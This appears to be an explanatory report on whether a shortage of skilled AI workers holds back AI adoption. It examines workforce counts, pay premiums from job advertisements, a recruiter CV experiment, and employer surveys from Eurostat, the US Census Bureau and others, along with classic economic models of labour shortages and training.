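# The shortage of skilled AI workers: whether it limits the growth of AI, and what training programmes do about it

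## What is a skilled AI worker, and what counts as a shortage?

A skilled AI worker is someone who can build artificial intelligence systems, adapt and maintain them, or use them well in another job. Employers, governments and international bodies often say that there are too few such people, and that this slows the spread of AI through the economy. Companies and governments now run training programmes based on that claim. Whether it is true depends on which workers are meant and what counts as "too few", and public discussion is vague about both.

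The phrase "AI talent" covers three groups with little in common. Frontier researchers develop the most capable models, at a few laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI specialists are the machine-learning engineers and similar workers who can build, adapt or maintain AI systems, mostly at ordinary companies. Everybody else who works with AI needs only AI literacy, which is the ability to use the tools sensibly, check their output and know their limits. A short course can begin to teach AI literacy but cannot train a frontier researcher, so a government that responds to a bidding war for researchers by teaching office staff to use chatbots is addressing a different problem.

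### Counting the specialists

Official statistics have no occupation called "AI worker". Labour force surveys group statisticians who can build a machine-learning model with those who cannot, and with actuaries, most of whom cannot. Green and Lamby (2023) addressed this problem by combining two kinds of data in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries*. They wrote it for the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of 38 mostly rich countries.

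They started from a commercial database of online job advertisements, which lists the skills each employer asks for. If an advertisement mentions at least one skill from a fixed list ("machine learning", "neural networks" and so on), it counts as an AI vacancy. The share of AI vacancies within an occupation then stands in for the share of people in that occupation who have AI skills. Multiply that share by the number of people in the occupation, which the labour force survey supplies, and add up over all occupations:

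$$AW = \sum_o A_o \cdot E_o$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of advertisements in occupation $o$ that ask for AI skills, and $E_o$ is the number of people employed in it. If 5% of advertisements for statisticians ask for an AI skill and a country employs 20,000 statisticians, the method counts 1,000 of them as AI workers, whether or not they build AI in their present job.

Green and Lamby estimate that AI workers made up just over 0.3% of employment on average in 2019, from 0.2% in Greece to 0.5% in the United Kingdom, up from under 0.1% in 2012. The 2019 average is probably too high, because employers advertise skilled jobs online more often than unskilled ones, and growing firms advertise more than shrinking ones. Green and Lamby also took the AI share of each occupation from American advertisements, which often ask for AI skills, and applied it to every country. The gap between Greece and the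 United Kingdom therefore reflects only their different mixes of occupations, and cannot show whether a Greek software engineer is less likely than a British one to know machine learning.

These figures predate the boom in generative AI, and the number today is surely larger. It is still small by any measure that has appeared since. The OECD's *AI and skills*, a policy brief from 2026, puts the share of workers who need advanced AI skills at under 1%, which is where the commonly quoted "about 1%" comes from; it is a ceiling, and the brief cites Green and Lamby for it. AI vacancies made up less than 1% of all postings in *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*. Outside the rich countries the picture is similar. eTrade for all's *Old skills new technologies* cites International Labour Organization figures in which AI and machine learning are around 1% of all the skills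 that online advertisements request in Brazil, Egypt, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, and less in Morocco, South Africa and Uruguay. (That is a share of skills, not of jobs, so it does not compare directly with the others.)

There is no comparable estimate for frontier researchers, who are counted within the 0.3%. At the other end of the range, the OECD brief lists the skills most workers need as digital skills, the ability to use, analyse and interpret data, managerial skills and problem-solving. This is a very wide definition of an AI-relevant skill, and much of it would also apply to working with spreadsheets.

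### The argument that skills hold AI back

Spelled out, the shortage argument runs like this:

1. AI raises output only in combination with people who can install it, use it and check it.
2. Such people are scarce.
3. Their number grows slowly, because training takes time.
4. Firms therefore adopt AI later, or less, than they otherwise would, and the economy grows less than it could.

The OECD brief makes nearly this argument. It says without qualification that a lack of skills is holding back adoption, and its evidence is mainly surveys in which employers name skills as a barrier. A 2026 draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) links adoption to growth. It says that productivity gains depend on how fast AI spreads, and that better infrastructure, data and skills can speed that up. This is a weaker claim than the brief's because skills are only one of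 several factors.

The best-known recent statement, in the OECD's *Economic Outlook* of June 2026 (OECD, 2026), is weaker still. The report is chiefly about war in the Middle East and energy prices. One paragraph reports no sign that AI is displacing workers at the level of whole industries, and ends with a clause about "a lack of workers with digital skills emerging as a barrier". It cites in support another OECD publication that had not yet come out. The clause is about digital skills, not AI skills, and calls the lack of them *a* barrier. A *Fortune* article, *OECD warns of ‘scarring effects,’ recession scenarios* (Lichtenberg, 2026), later called it "the bottleneck", but the *Outlook* offered no evidence that it is the one thing holding everything else up.

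### Why economists distrust the word

Economists dispute the scarcity claim, because in a market a higher price usually fixes a shortage. In *How to define labour shortage*, Köllő, Nagy and Tóth compare a shortage of labour to a shortage of Ferraris, which doesn't exist for anybody willing to pay enough. An employer who cannot find a machine-learning engineer at €60,000 may find one easily at €90,000. In that case, the employer's budget is too small, or perhaps the project isn't worth €90,000 a year.

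*Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999) describes a milder version of the same confusion. Employers get used to a certain quality of applicant while labour is plentiful. When the market tightens, they have to pay more or accept someone less ideal, and they report a shortage even though they fill the post with a qualified person.

Veneri cites the economists David Blank and George Stigler, who in 1957 distinguished three meanings of "shortage". The first is that there are fewer engineers than the country ought to have, by some social or political standard. The second is that employers want to hire more engineers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. The third is that the number of engineers is growing more slowly than the number employers want at recent salaries. Blank and Stigler preferred the third meaning because pay should then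 rise, which can be checked.

Governments that talk about an AI shortage often mean one by the social or political standard, which is having fewer skilled workers than the nation is supposed to need. RAND's *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?* notes that when market demand goes unmet, employers offer higher salaries, which draw in new people. A shortfall against a national target doesn't correct itself this way, and it can continue indefinitely because officials can always raise the target.

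Here, a skill shortage means that employers cannot fill posts at the pay on offer because demand has grown faster than pay and supply have adjusted. A skill gap means that the people already in those posts lack an ability they need. In the OECD brief, nearly two in five small and medium-sized firms had faced a shortage of workers in the previous two years, and a third reported that their staff lacked skills or experience. Hiring may fix a shortage, but a gap calls for training. A lack of AI literacy is nearly always a gap, since few firms leave an accounting post unfilled because no applicant can use a chatbot.

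Employers' complaints are poor evidence of a shortage. Köllő and colleagues report that more than 80% of Hungarian industrial companies complained of one, while barely 2% of posts were vacant. They also cite research on Russian firms in which those that complained were less efficient than average, paid less, and did not raise pay when they were short of workers. Köllő and colleagues say such firms are often hoping for state money. Similarly, *Is There Really a STEM Workforce Shortage?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that the businesses, universities and research agencies leading the American debate about scientists and engineers gain from a larger supply of them.

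Vacancy counts can also understate a shortage. Köllő and colleagues add that some firms never advertise because they assume they couldn't find the people they need at a wage they could afford. If a plant shelves a machine-vision project for lack of an engineer and never advertises the job, the count misses it.

Data on employment, pay and unemployment don't settle the matter either. Veneri, an economist at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, looked for American occupations in which, between 1992 and 1997, employment and pay had both grown much faster than average and unemployment was well below average. Seven of 68 occupations met all three criteria, and only one of them, special education teachers, showed other evidence of a tight market. None of the seven was a computing job, although information technology had led press stories about shortages in those years. Veneri called the cut-offs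 somewhat arbitrary, so the result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to infer a shortage from fast employment growth alone.

### How a shortage can last

Economists still use the explanation in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) of how a shortage can last for years even when pay is free to rise. The paper examined the American market for engineers and scientists in the 1950s, when employers complained of shortages much as they now do about AI workers. Arrow and Capron were nevertheless sceptical of these complaints, and remarked on "how little direct evidence" there was.

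A shortage can persist because pay takes time to adjust to growing demand. A firm needs time to notice that it cannot hire at its current salary and to decide on a higher one, and workers need time to hear about the offer and move. If demand stopped growing, pay would catch up and the shortage would end. But as long as demand keeps growing, the market-clearing salary also rises, and actual pay lags behind it.

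Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many linked occupations at once. For a single occupation it reduces to a few lines. Call pay $p$, and let $X$ be the shortage, meaning the posts employers want to fill at that pay minus the people available. Pay rises in proportion to the shortage, so $dp/dt = kX$, where $k$ measures how quickly employers react. Demand grows by $e$ posts a year at any given pay. Each extra unit of pay attracts $a$ more workers and makes employers give up $b$ posts. Then

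$$\frac{dX}{dt} = e - k(a+b)X$$

Starting from zero, the shortage grows until the two terms on the right cancel, at $X = e/\big(k(a+b)\big)$, and stays there as long as demand keeps growing. It is larger when demand grows fast, and smaller when employers react quickly or workers respond strongly to pay. Pay then rises at a steady $e/(a+b)$ a year. This rate does not depend on $k$, so two occupations can show the same growth in pay while one has a severe shortage and the other a slight one. A pay rise is therefore a sign of rising demand but a poor measure of how many posts are empty.

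The equation assumes that new workers appear as soon as pay rises, but in practice they may need a degree first. Suppose 1,000 AI specialists fill 1,000 posts. Each year employers raise pay by 5%, and the number of posts they want to fill at the pay they offer grows by 30%. For the first three years the supply of specialists grows by only 10% a year, because the new graduates enrolled before the boom. After that, larger classes graduate and supply also grows by 30% a year.

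| Year | Pay (year 0 = 100) | Posts employers want to fill | Specialists | Unfilled posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 105 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 200 |
| 2 | 110 | 1,690 | 1,210 | 480 |
| 3 | 116 | 2,197 | 1,331 | 866 |
| 4 | 122 | 2,856 | 1,730 | 1,126 |
| 5 | 128 | 3,713 | 2,249 | 1,464 |

By year 5, pay has risen by 28% and universities have greatly expanded their classes, but 39% of posts are still empty, the same share as in year 3. The late graduates keep that share from rising but do not close the shortage. If demand stops growing after year 5 while the large classes keep graduating, there are about 3,800 specialists for 3,713 posts by year 7, a small surplus. That is a risk for anyone planning a four-year degree programme in response to this year's complaints.

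One reason employers with so many vacancies would raise pay by only 5% is that offering more to new hires can mean paying existing staff more too. Take a firm with 20 specialists on $100,000 each that must offer $115,000 to attract one more. If it must also raise the other 20 to $115,000, the extra specialist costs it $415,000 in the first year. Veneri lists this among the reasons why employers try recruitment drives, overtime and looser job requirements before they raise pay.

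Thirty per cent a year is a fast rate, chosen to make the effect visible. Green and Lamby estimate that the AI workforce roughly tripled between 2012 and 2019, growing by about 17% a year. LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026), a brief from a research institute in Luxembourg, found that vacancies listing AI skills in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg rose by 29% from 2018 to 2023, or about 5% a year. An ordinary labour market should have little trouble keeping up with that pace. Green and Lamby also found that pay for AI workers had grown no faster than pay in general up to 2019, whereas Arrow and Capron's account implies that it would grow faster in a serious shortage.

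### Who should pay for training

Firms short of skilled people could train their own, but they may do too little of it. The standard explanation comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964). Becker distinguished training that is useful only to the firm that provides it, such as how to run its in-house software, from general training, which is just as useful to other employers. Nearly all AI training is general, because someone who has learned to build a machine-learning model, or to catch a chatbot's mistakes, can do it anywhere.

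Suppose a course costs a firm $5,000 and makes a worker worth $3,000 a year more to any employer in the industry. Afterwards, a rival can offer that worker up to $3,000 a year more. The first firm must either match the offer or lose the worker, and in both cases it has paid for the course without getting the benefit. A firm that foresees this won't pay for the course.

Becker argued that workers have a reason to pay for the training themselves, either directly or by accepting lower pay while they learn, because they get the higher wage. The case for public money also depends on many workers being unable to do this. Banks are reluctant to lend for training in data analysis because, unlike a mortgage, the loan isn't secured by an asset, and a 50-year-old clerk with a family may be unable to take a pay cut for a year for the chance of a better job. In such cases worthwhile training doesn't happen,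 and a subsidy can pay for itself.

Despite the risk of poaching, firms pay for a good deal of general training. According to the OECD brief, more than half of workers who use AI say their employer has funded some. Workers don't change jobs at the first better offer, and rivals cannot easily tell how much someone learned on a course, so the firm that trains them keeps part of the gain. The weaker the threat of poaching, the more likely it is that public money pays for courses that companies would have bought anyway.

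### When skills are the binding constraint

A shortage of skilled workers limits AI's growth if those workers are the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise output or adoption when more of the other inputs alone would not. None of the definitions above quite covers this. Adoption here means a firm's use of AI, though surveys differ on what counts as use. The test is whether more firms would use AI if there were more skilled people and everything else stayed the same.

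A shortage of AI specialists may not be what limits the use of AI, and their supply can limit it even when there is no shortage. For example, a hospital may have three empty posts for AI specialists and also have patient records that no software can read. Filling the posts would change little until somebody fixed the records. In another industry, there may be no empty posts because pay has risen so far that large banks have hired the specialists and small manufacturers have given up looking. An economist would see no shortage, yet another thousand specialists would bring pay down and some of those manufacturers would try to hire again.

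More workers of almost any kind would lower their pay somewhat and lead to somewhat more hiring, so the answer to the test will seldom be a flat no. The important question is how large the effect is compared with that of spending the same money on data, software or computing power. The answer may also differ between the groups. Extra frontier researchers might produce better models, extra specialists might get more installations working, and wider AI literacy might increase the use of tools that a firm has already bought.

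## How scarce are AI skills, judging by pay and hiring?

If AI skills are scarce, employers should be paying extra for them. Nearly every study finds that they do, but estimates of the extra pay range from under 4% to 62%. The estimates all come from online job advertisements, and they differ mostly because the researchers compared different jobs.

### What the pay premium measures

*Skills or degree?* (Bone, González Ehlinger and Stephany, 2025) examined about 11 million British job advertisements from 2018 to mid-2024 and estimated that employers offered 23% more pay when they asked for AI skills, a figure that is widely quoted. The same method gave a premium of 33% for a PhD. An earlier version of the study, *Skills or a degree?*, put the premiums at 16% for AI skills and 17% for a PhD. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) compares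 the 23% with about 13% for a master's degree and 8% for a bachelor's, and attributes the AI premium to a global skills shortage.

Studies of this kind usually fit an equation of roughly this form to the advertisements:

$$\ln w_i = \alpha + \beta\,AI_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the salary in advertisement $i$, and $AI_i$ is 1 if the advertisement lists at least one AI skill and 0 otherwise. $X_i$ stands for the other factors the researchers hold constant, such as the region or the degree required, and $\varepsilon_i$ for the factors they cannot observe. The premium is approximately $\beta$, so a value of 0.09 means about 9% more pay. The estimate depends heavily on what $X_i$ includes. If it leaves out occupation, the researchers may be comparing a machine-learning engineer with a sales manager in the same industry who needs a similar degree.

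Researchers who compare similar jobs find much smaller premiums. García Lázaro (2025), in *Habilidades en inteligencia artificial y prima salarial en los mercados laborales locales*, sorted 21 million British advertisements into about 83,000 local labour markets and held constant the job title, place, year and other skills listed. The premium was at most 3.7% for 2012 to 2023 as a whole, but 8.6% from 2020 onwards and indistinguishable from zero before that. Rony (2026), in *LLM Meets Job Advertisements*, held occupation and region constant and found a premium of about 9% for 2016 to 2022, but only among advertisements that already mentioned computing skills. A third British paper, *The Digital Skill Premium* (2025), by García Lázaro and four colleagues, gives a premium of 5.8% for digital skills in general within the same role. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, report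 that its figure for AI and cybersecurity skills is about 9%.

The 62% premium comes from PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, describes it as the difference in pay between comparable roles. But according to a note under the chart, PwC used a cruder method, comparing pay in all of a sector's job advertisements that ask for AI skills with pay in all those that don't. In consumer businesses that can mean comparing a data scientist with a shop assistant, which is probably why the premium there is 118%. PwC's measure is also unstable. Employment Hero's *AI Skills Now Pay 34% More in the UK* (2026) reports PwC figures showing that the British premium rose from 11% to 34.2% in one year. Salaries rarely change that much in a year, so the mix of jobs asking for AI skills must have changed.

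| Study | Advertisements | Held constant | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Worldwide, 2025 | Sector | 62% |
| Castaneda and colleagues | United States, end of 2025 | Industry, education, experience, state | Nearly 30% |
| Bone and colleagues | United Kingdom, 2018 to mid-2024 | Education, among other things | 23% |
| Rony | United Kingdom, 2016 to 2022, computing skills only | Occupation, region | About 9% |
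| García Lázaro | United Kingdom, 2020 to 2023 | Job title, place, year, other skills | 8.6% |

The premium mostly shrinks as the jobs being compared become more alike, although the estimates also cover different periods and countries. One reason is that employers who ask for AI skills tend to want people who are abler in other ways too. AI job advertisements list about three times as many skills as others, according to INET Oxford, an economics institute at the University of Oxford. The other reason is that richer firms ask for AI skills more often. For example, a bank might offer £70,000 for an analyst with AI skills and £67,000 for one without, while a small retailer offers £50,000 for an ordinary analyst. The AI post pays 20% more than the average of the two ordinary posts, but less than 5% more than the bank's own ordinary post.

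Studies that compare pay within the same job title can also miss part of the gain. If a data analyst earning £45,000 learns AI and becomes a machine-learning engineer earning £65,000, such a study leaves out the whole £20,000 rise. García Lázaro also left out the best-paid 2% of advertisements, and used a list of AI skills so broad that it caught nearly 99% of posts for Python developers, many of whom write ordinary software. In the American data, only about 36% of advertisements show any salary, and the pay offers that frontier researchers negotiate in private are mostly missing. AI skills probably add something under 10% to pay in the same job, and perhaps 20% to 30% for a worker who uses them to reach a better job or a richer employer.

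### What recruiters do with an AI skill on a CV

Studies of job advertisements cannot rule out that people with AI skills are also more able in general. An experiment can, because the researchers invent the applicants. For *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) recruited 1,725 people with hiring experience through Prolific, an online survey panel, in August and September 2025. They report 921 participants in the United Kingdom and 729 in the United States; the abstract also mentions Germany, which may account for the remaining 75. Each participant looked at 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs for one job (office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer) and chose which applicant in each pair they would rather interview, giving 22,195 comparisons in total.

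Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the CVs to a fixed plan, with degrees from unremarkable universities so that a famous name would not influence anybody. One CV in a pair had no AI skills, claimed them in the applicant's own words, or backed them with a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a technology company or a university. The skills suited the job: automated scheduling for the office assistant, image generation for the designer, and building software on language models for the engineer. The skills for the first two jobs are closer to AI literacy than to specialist knowledge.

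Recruiters with no preference about AI skills would choose each CV in an evenly matched pair half the time. AI skills raised an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 8 to 15 percentage points. The chance was 62% with a company certificate and 61% with a university certificate, and nearly as high for applicants who claimed the skills without a certificate. Engineers gained most, with a chance of up to about 72% if they had a LinkedIn certificate. Designers who claimed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing. Among recruiters for design jobs, 44% wrote negatively about AI, compared with 22% of those hiring engineers.

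In other pairs, one applicant had a disadvantage. A 60-year-old without AI skills was chosen over a 32-year-old between 30% and 38% of the time, depending on the job, while certificates brought older engineers and office assistants roughly level with younger applicants. Stephany and colleagues also conclude that, for office assistants without a degree, a university certificate helps much more than simply claiming to have AI skills, but their regression gives this little support. The certificate multiplied the odds of an interview by about 2.8 and the claim by about 2.5, a difference well within the margin of error. The other two kinds of certificate helped less than the claim.

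The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the work. Microsoft sells AI tools and owns LinkedIn, so it benefits if workers believe that AI skills get them interviews, although a seller of courses would not want to find that certificates bring a poor return. A more serious problem with the design is that the rival in the evenly matched pairs had no extra certificate of any kind, so some of the advantage might come from having any additional skill. The choices were also hypothetical and involved no salary. Recruiters who used AI at least weekly picked the AI-skilled engineer nearly 75% of the time, while those who used it monthly or less had almost no preference.

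Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Finextra's *AI skills are more likely to land you a job interview* describes a British study in which graduates with business-related AI courses on their CVs got more interviews. Stephany and colleagues cite a field experiment, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills* (2025), in which the value of signalling AI skills depended heavily on context.

Even taken at face value, the experiment shows that recruiters want AI skills, not that they have trouble finding them. Recruiters can prefer applicants with a driving licence even in a town where nearly everybody has one. Recruiters had to choose one CV from each pair, so if every applicant listed AI skills, nobody would gain from it.

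### Pay and vacancies since 2022

Pay that keeps rising faster than in other work is better evidence of a shortage than high pay alone, since surgeons have earned more than average for generations. Green and Lamby did not find such a rise for AI workers up to 2019, but Castaneda and colleagues found one afterwards in ten million American job advertisements. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI skills featured in 1% to 1.5% of advertisements and brought 15% to 20% more pay. By the end of 2025, they featured in nearly 3.5% and brought almost 30% more. Relative pay rose by roughly 3% to 4% a year while the share of advertisements more than doubled, which is good evidence that demand has grown faster than supply.

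The premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms, which may be bidding for specialists they did not seek before. Castaneda and colleagues also point out that an AI post differs more from the typical job at a small firm than at a large one, which would inflate the premium at small firms.

British demand has been less steady. PwC's *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026) reports that advertisements asking for AI skills fell from about 182,000 in 2022 to 112,000 in 2024, then recovered to 180,000 in 2025. Total vacancies fell by 6.6% during the recovery, according to PwC's *UK AI hiring and wages surge as they outpace jobs market* (2026). But nearly all of the increase was in posts for people who use AI in another job, and so need AI literacy and applied skills. Posts for people who develop AI rose by only about 2,600, to roughly 15,000, or 8% of the advertisements asking for AI skills.

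Rising pay can accompany fast adoption as easily as slow adoption, because firms bid up salaries when they are hiring. Higher pay slows adoption only to the extent that it stops projects from going ahead. For example, a £500,000 project might need three engineers, who would cost £180,000 at ordinary rates. A 23% premium adds about £41,000, or 8% of the budget, and a 9% premium adds about £16,000, or 3%. The firm might drop a project that would barely have paid for itself, but not one that it expects to return twice its cost. Showing that scarce skills hold back AI therefore requires evidence of cancelled projects, which salary data don't record.

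### Posts that employers cannot fill

Vacancies that stay open are more direct evidence of scarcity, though the surveys that count them are weak. For the *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), carried out for the British government, the consultancy Gardiner & Theobald invited 3,940 organisations to take part in January 2025, and 119 replied. The respondents were self-selected, two-thirds of them develop AI products for sale, and half are in London. Only 66 said whether they had found any AI vacancy hard to fill, and 35% of those, or about 23, had. In a similar survey in 2020, the figure was 69%.

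Gardiner & Theobald nevertheless write of a critical skills gap. Almost all respondents (97%) named at least one gap in the AI labour market, and 28% said that a lack of technical skills had affected their business goals. As in Hungary, complaints were far more common than empty posts. The data are also inconsistent, because 64 organisations gave reasons why vacancies were hard to fill, nearly three times as many as had reported a hard-to-fill vacancy. Either the 35% is too low or some were giving their opinion of the market. The samples are too small to show how far hiring difficulty has really fallen since 2020, but they contain no evidence that it has got worse.

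ManpowerGroup's survey is far larger but less relevant, because it covers roles of every kind. The staffing company interviewed 39,063 employers in 41 countries in October 2025, and 72% reported difficulty filling roles. Fortune (2025) presented this as a shortage of talent rather than of jobs, even as hiring cooled and workers in neighbouring roles complained of layoffs. ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage* (2026) shows that the figure had already risen from 40% in 2016 to 75% in 2022, before generative AI could have had much effect on it, and that it has fallen since a peak of 77% in 2023. China, one of the two leading countries in AI, has the lowest figure, 48%.

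On the separate question of which skills are hardest to find, ManpowerGroup's *Global Talent Shortage Reaches Turning Point as AI Skills Claim Top Spot* (2026) puts AI development first at 20%, narrowly ahead of AI literacy and engineering at 19% each and sales and marketing at 18%. Only 19% of employers said they were raising wages to deal with shortages, while 27% were training their staff. ManpowerGroup sells recruitment services, which is a reason for caution about its talk of a talent crisis.

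### A lack of experience

In the British survey, specialists accounted for 44% of the hard-to-fill vacancies and leaders, who need management skills as well, for 42%. The other 14% were jobs that involve some AI but are mainly about something else. Employers said in interviews that senior posts in data architecture and strategy were especially hard to fill, because the person must already have worked with many parts of a company's technology.

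The reasons employers gave have changed in the same direction. In 2020, 65% blamed a lack of technical skills and 40% a lack of work experience. In 2025 the figures were 30% and 31%. The samples are so small that the exact figures are unreliable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than half in complaints about technical skills. The fall suggests that Britain now has more people who know the techniques, and that employers want people who have already used them in a business.

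Experience takes longer to gain than knowledge. Few people have built products on generative AI for more than four years, because hardly any firm was doing so before ChatGPT. Higher salaries move experienced engineers between firms but don't increase their total number. An employer can instead hire a capable beginner and wait for them to gain experience, but small firms rarely do. Graduates held 14% of the AI roles at the small and medium-sized firms in the survey, against 44% at the large ones. Gardiner & Theobald suggest that smaller firms lack the staff and money to train them. Smaller firms therefore depend on larger companies to employ beginners first, at a time when some kinds of entry-level job are disappearing.

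## What do firms say stops them from using AI?

Surveys that ask firms what stops them from using AI have produced very different results, but they questioned very different groups of firms and offered them different lists of answers. In research by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, 49% of British organisations named a lack of AI and digital skills as their main constraint. When the US Census Bureau asked businesses with no plans to use AI why they had none, only about 6% of those in North Carolina named a lack of skilled workers.

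### Executives who have already bought AI

The British figure appears in City AM's *Almost half UK firms cite AI skills shortage as barrier to growth*. The organisations described what stops them from scaling AI, or using it widely after early trials, so their answers have little bearing on firms that haven't started. City AM gives no sample size. AWS also sells AI services, so a lack of skills is a more convenient explanation for disappointing results than a lack of useful products. The same article describes a study by The Positive Group, which found that leaders' behaviour affects how fast firms can scale AI, a finding that is also close to the company's own business of leadership consultancy.

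Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in companies. It called talent the biggest barrier to adoption when it announced the Irish results, but only 50 of the executives were in Ireland. Even if Deloitte had picked those 50 at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so another sample could easily have put a different barrier first, even one that scored several points lower. The Irish executives had already decided to use AI and wanted more from it, and 92% expected their spending on it to rise in the next financial year.

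A writer for AEI, an American think tank, collected business surveys on AI bottlenecks and found that managers consistently cited obstacles other than skills: poor and fragmented data, IT systems that don't connect, and the difficulty of measuring whether AI had achieved anything.

### Seventy per cent of which firms?

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, sells no AI tools or consultancy, and its figure for missing skills is the highest of all. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, explains how the figure arises. In 2025, 70.31% of firms that had considered AI but did not use it cited a lack of relevant expertise. The next most common reasons were unclear legal consequences (53.61%) and worries about data protection (52.72%). Only 17.79% thought AI was not useful to them.

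However, firms that had considered AI without using it made up just 11.1% of all firms. Take 1,000 EU firms with ten or more workers. About 200 use AI, 111 have considered it but don't use it, and the other 690 or so have never considered it. Eurostat counts reasons only from the 111, and 78 of them cite missing expertise:

$$0.7031 \times 0.111 \approx 0.078$$

The barrier therefore applies to about 7.8% of firms. Both percentages are correct, but they answer different questions. If you want to know what discourages firms that have thought about AI, the answer is missing expertise, by a wide margin. If you want to know how many more firms would use AI if expertise were suddenly plentiful, the 7.8% is the better guide, and it implies that adoption would rise from 20% to at most about 28%. (That ignores any of the 690 that would start to consider AI if experts were easier to find.)

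The real gain would be smaller, because firms could give several reasons. The shares citing legal uncertainty and a lack of expertise add up to 123.9%, so at least 23.9% of the 111 firms cited both. That is at least a third of the firms that lack expertise, and hiring an engineer would not resolve their legal uncertainty.

*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) uses the same Eurostat data but gives much smaller percentages, which appear to be shares of all firms. It reports that 10.51% of firms with 50 to 249 employees and 10.32% of larger firms cited a lack of expertise. Only 2.09% of the medium-sized firms said AI was not useful, but firms that had never considered AI are not among those giving reasons, so this figure doesn't support Markeviciute's conclusion that the majority understand that AI might be useful to them.

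Comparisons between countries are just as misleading. Medium-sized firms cite missing expertise most often in Denmark (15.44%), Germany (14.63%) and Finland (13.99%). Yet Denmark and Finland lead the EU in using AI, at 42% and 37.8% of firms, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In Bulgaria, where only 8.55% of firms use AI, just 3.56% of all firms cite missing expertise. That share is low because fewer Bulgarian firms have considered AI and found out what they lack, not because Bulgaria has a better supply of AI specialists than Denmark. Among the Bulgarian firms that did consider AI, 72.69% cite missing expertise, close to the EU average.

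The share citing a lack of expertise has also barely changed while adoption has grown. It was 70.89% in 2024, while AI use in the EU rose from about 8% of firms in 2023 to 20% in 2025, partly because Eurostat added an eighth technology to its definition. Many firms evidently overcame the lack of expertise or never faced it. To find out whether it slows adoption, economists have begun to compare industries using regressions on Eurostat's data.

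### American businesses with no plans for AI

The US Census Bureau runs a far larger survey, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers in six panels and questions each panel once every 12 weeks. It included a supplement on AI between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, around 10% of the sample, and that 18% of firms used AI in some business function. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more.

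For the country as a whole, Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that firms with no plans for AI most often said it did not apply to their operations. Roughly 20% had safety concerns, and a similar share lacked knowledge of what AI can do. Smith (2026), in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, gives a longer list for one state:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of North Carolina firms without plans |
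|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

North Carolina firms are close to the national average in their use of AI (18.9% against 17.9%) and their plans to use it, and their main reasons for not using it match the national ones. The share citing a lack of skilled staff is therefore probably low in other states too, though figures for a single state have a larger margin of error.

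The 6% still understates how many American firms have trouble finding people. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows that the question went only to businesses that did not plan to use AI in the next six months. A manufacturer that wants AI but has advertised for an engineer and found nobody will probably say that it plans to use AI, or that it doesn't know, so it won't be asked the question. The Census Bureau therefore collected reasons from the least interested firms, whereas Eurostat collected them from firms that had considered using AI.

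Most of the contradiction disappears when both surveys' results are expressed as a share of all firms. In North Carolina, 56.4% of firms had no plans for AI, or 564 in every 1,000, and about 34 of those 564 cited a lack of skilled staff. The European figure is 78 in every 1,000 firms. The gap between 70% and 6% therefore shrinks to one between about 8% and 3%. Some of the remaining gap must come from the kinds of firm covered, since the Census Bureau includes businesses with one to four employees, while Eurostat leaves out any with fewer than ten.

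The surveys also word the answers differently. Eurostat's "lack of relevant expertise" could mean that a firm has nobody to install AI or that its managers know too little about it, while the Census Bureau lists these separately. If lack of knowledge also counts as missing expertise, the American total is between 124 and 158 firms per 1,000, depending on how many ticked both boxes, which is well above the European figure. One could therefore use the same data to argue that American firms cite a lack of skills half as often as European ones, or nearly twice as often.

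Nine in ten businesses did not reply, so the answers may also be skewed in ways that nobody can check. An older Census Bureau survey avoids this problem, because the law required manufacturers to answer it. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses that survey to study about 28,500 factories and other manufacturing sites, 22.8% of which used AI in 2021. Manufacturers most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. The data predate generative AI and cover a single sector, but they support the Census Bureau's later finding that firms more often doubt the usefulness of AI than lack the people to run it.

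### The answers on offer

Lack of skills is again the most common reason in the European Central Bank's survey. In *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues analyse answers that senior executives in 12 countries gave, mostly by telephone, in December 2025. Firms that used AI little or not at all could choose up to two reasons from a list of six. Lack of AI skills came to 25%, concerns about data, privacy and ethics to 19%, incompatible systems to 19%, "not useful" to 16%, distrust of the results to 13%, and costs greater than the benefits to 9%.

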